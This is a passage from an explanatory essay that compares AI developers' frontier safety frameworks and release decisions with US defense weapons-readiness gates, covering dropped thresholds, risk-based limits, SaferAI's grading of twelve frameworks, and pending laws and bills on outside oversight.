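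Until December 2024, a US official who wanted to pass an immature weapon through the gate needed a formal waiver and had to explain it to Congress. An AI developer rarely needs a waiver, because it can change its own rules. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, in August 2025, left them out. Version 2.0 of Google's framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, while version 3.0 gave no figure. Stelling's group notes that such changes may reflect what a company has learned, but that outsiders cannot tell unless the company explains them. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause.

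The Department of Defense is the buyer, so it can refuse to pay a contractor for the next phase of a program. No outsider has this power over an AI developer. The Department often fails to use it, but the money still comes from someone other than the company doing the work. An AI developer judges its own model, bears the cost of the delay if it withholds the model, and earns the revenue if it releases it. Developers do sometimes hold a model back. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. But outsiders have to rely on developers being willing to do this again when a delay would cost them more.

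### Who pays for a wrong pass

When officials approve an immature weapon, taxpayers pay for the rework and troops wait longer or get less than they were promised. The damage builds up over years, and officials can usually still cancel the program. When a developer wrongly approves a model, the victims may be people who never chose to use it, such as the owners of a hacked computer system. The harm can be sudden, and the developer cannot recall the model's weights once thieves have copied them.

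A developer that would pay for only part of the damage from a disaster has less reason to make its own gate strict. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, and that a short delay costing $50 million would remove the danger. The expected loss from releasing now is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, so society benefits from the delay. But if the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, and it saves money by releasing now. It may still wait out of good intentions or fear for its reputation.

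Wrongly holding a model back also does harm. Patients may wait longer for a drug, or defenders for a tool that finds flaws in their software. Wrongly delaying a weapon may leave forces without it when a threat arrives. But a delay usually ends, so the case for accepting some unnecessary delays is stronger where the harm from going ahead could be permanent.

### Thresholds stated as risk

Some researchers want developers to set their thresholds in terms of the probability and size of a disaster, as in the calculation above. One reason is that capability thresholds are vague. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" in making a weapon. British government guidance recommends thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them.

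Another reason is that the danger depends on more than a model's abilities. The same model is less dangerous when only 50 vetted biologists can use it than when it is on a public website. A threshold stated as risk accounts for the users, the safeguards and the number of likely attackers.

For example, a developer might accept no more than 0.0001 expected mass-casualty attacks a year because of its model, or one in 10,000 years. Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse the model for this purpose, 5 percent of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help raises the chance of success for each of those by 0.1 percentage points:

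200 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.01 attacks a year

This is 100 times the limit. To meet the limit by improving the safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the share of attackers who get through to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. By the earlier formula, it would need about 6,000 failed attacks to support that claim. A limit on risk can thus give the frameworks the measurable standard they lack.

Nobody knows these inputs well. If the number of attackers and the model's effect could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from 0.0001 attacks a year, which just meets the limit, to one a year. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose favorable figures. A capability test at least produces a result that others can try to reproduce.

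It makes more sense to use the risk limit earlier, to set how dangerous an ability must be to count and how well the safeguards must work. The model and safeguards can then be tested against those standards. Stelling's group recommends something close to this. No developer in the group's study had stated the probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI had done part of this by giving rough numbers for how much harm counts as severe.

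### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, and gave firm commitments more credit than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The table shows the five highest overall scores.

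| Framework | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
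| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is the most useful for judging what is feasible. A developer that matched its best peer's current practice on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries have long experience with risk officers, audits and board committees.

The individual scores are less reliable. The researchers graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short document could do badly. They did not judge whether a promised process was any good. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, an earlier grading that looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Some of the grades are also out of date. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which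 still included the commitment to pause.

The overall score is also an average, so it has the same defect as an average of readiness levels. A company could make up for having no rule about when to stop by describing its governance in detail. Ranking the companies by their weakest area instead would put OpenAI first with 28 percent and Anthropic second with 21. No framework scored above 50 percent on the criterion closest to a gate, which is a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

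The developers make their case mostly in their frameworks. Google describes the research as early and evolving, and says it cannot always know which safeguards will suit models more capable than today's. It wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It also argues that some of the costliest protections do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

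Stelling's group accepts part of this, saying that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that flexible wording may be practical. Uncertainty is a good reason not to prescribe an exact filter for a model that does not exist yet, but it doesn't justify leaving out who decides, what evidence they need, or what happens if the evidence falls short. A weapon program with immature technology faces the same uncertainty, and GAO still expects its maturation plan to specify the tests, the dates and a backup.

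### Laws, auditors and the power to block a model

Two sets of rules already give outsiders some oversight of the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage risks from internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their framework to the EU's AI Office.

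These rules make it riskier for a company to break its promises, but they rely mainly on documents the companies write themselves. It is harder to catch a developer breaking vague commitments, and Stelling's group notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. The fine is also small compared with the money at stake, at less than 0.002 percent of what Anthropic's planned share sale would raise.

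On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments follow from a voluntary accord signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. The companies will choose their own auditors, much as a weapons program's manager usually recruits the readiness assessors.

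Only the proposals before Congress would create something like a decision authority outside the company. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three, none of which is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

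Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like Milestone B, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A developer with inconclusive tests could release its model under Anthropic's draft but might have to wait under Schiff's bill.
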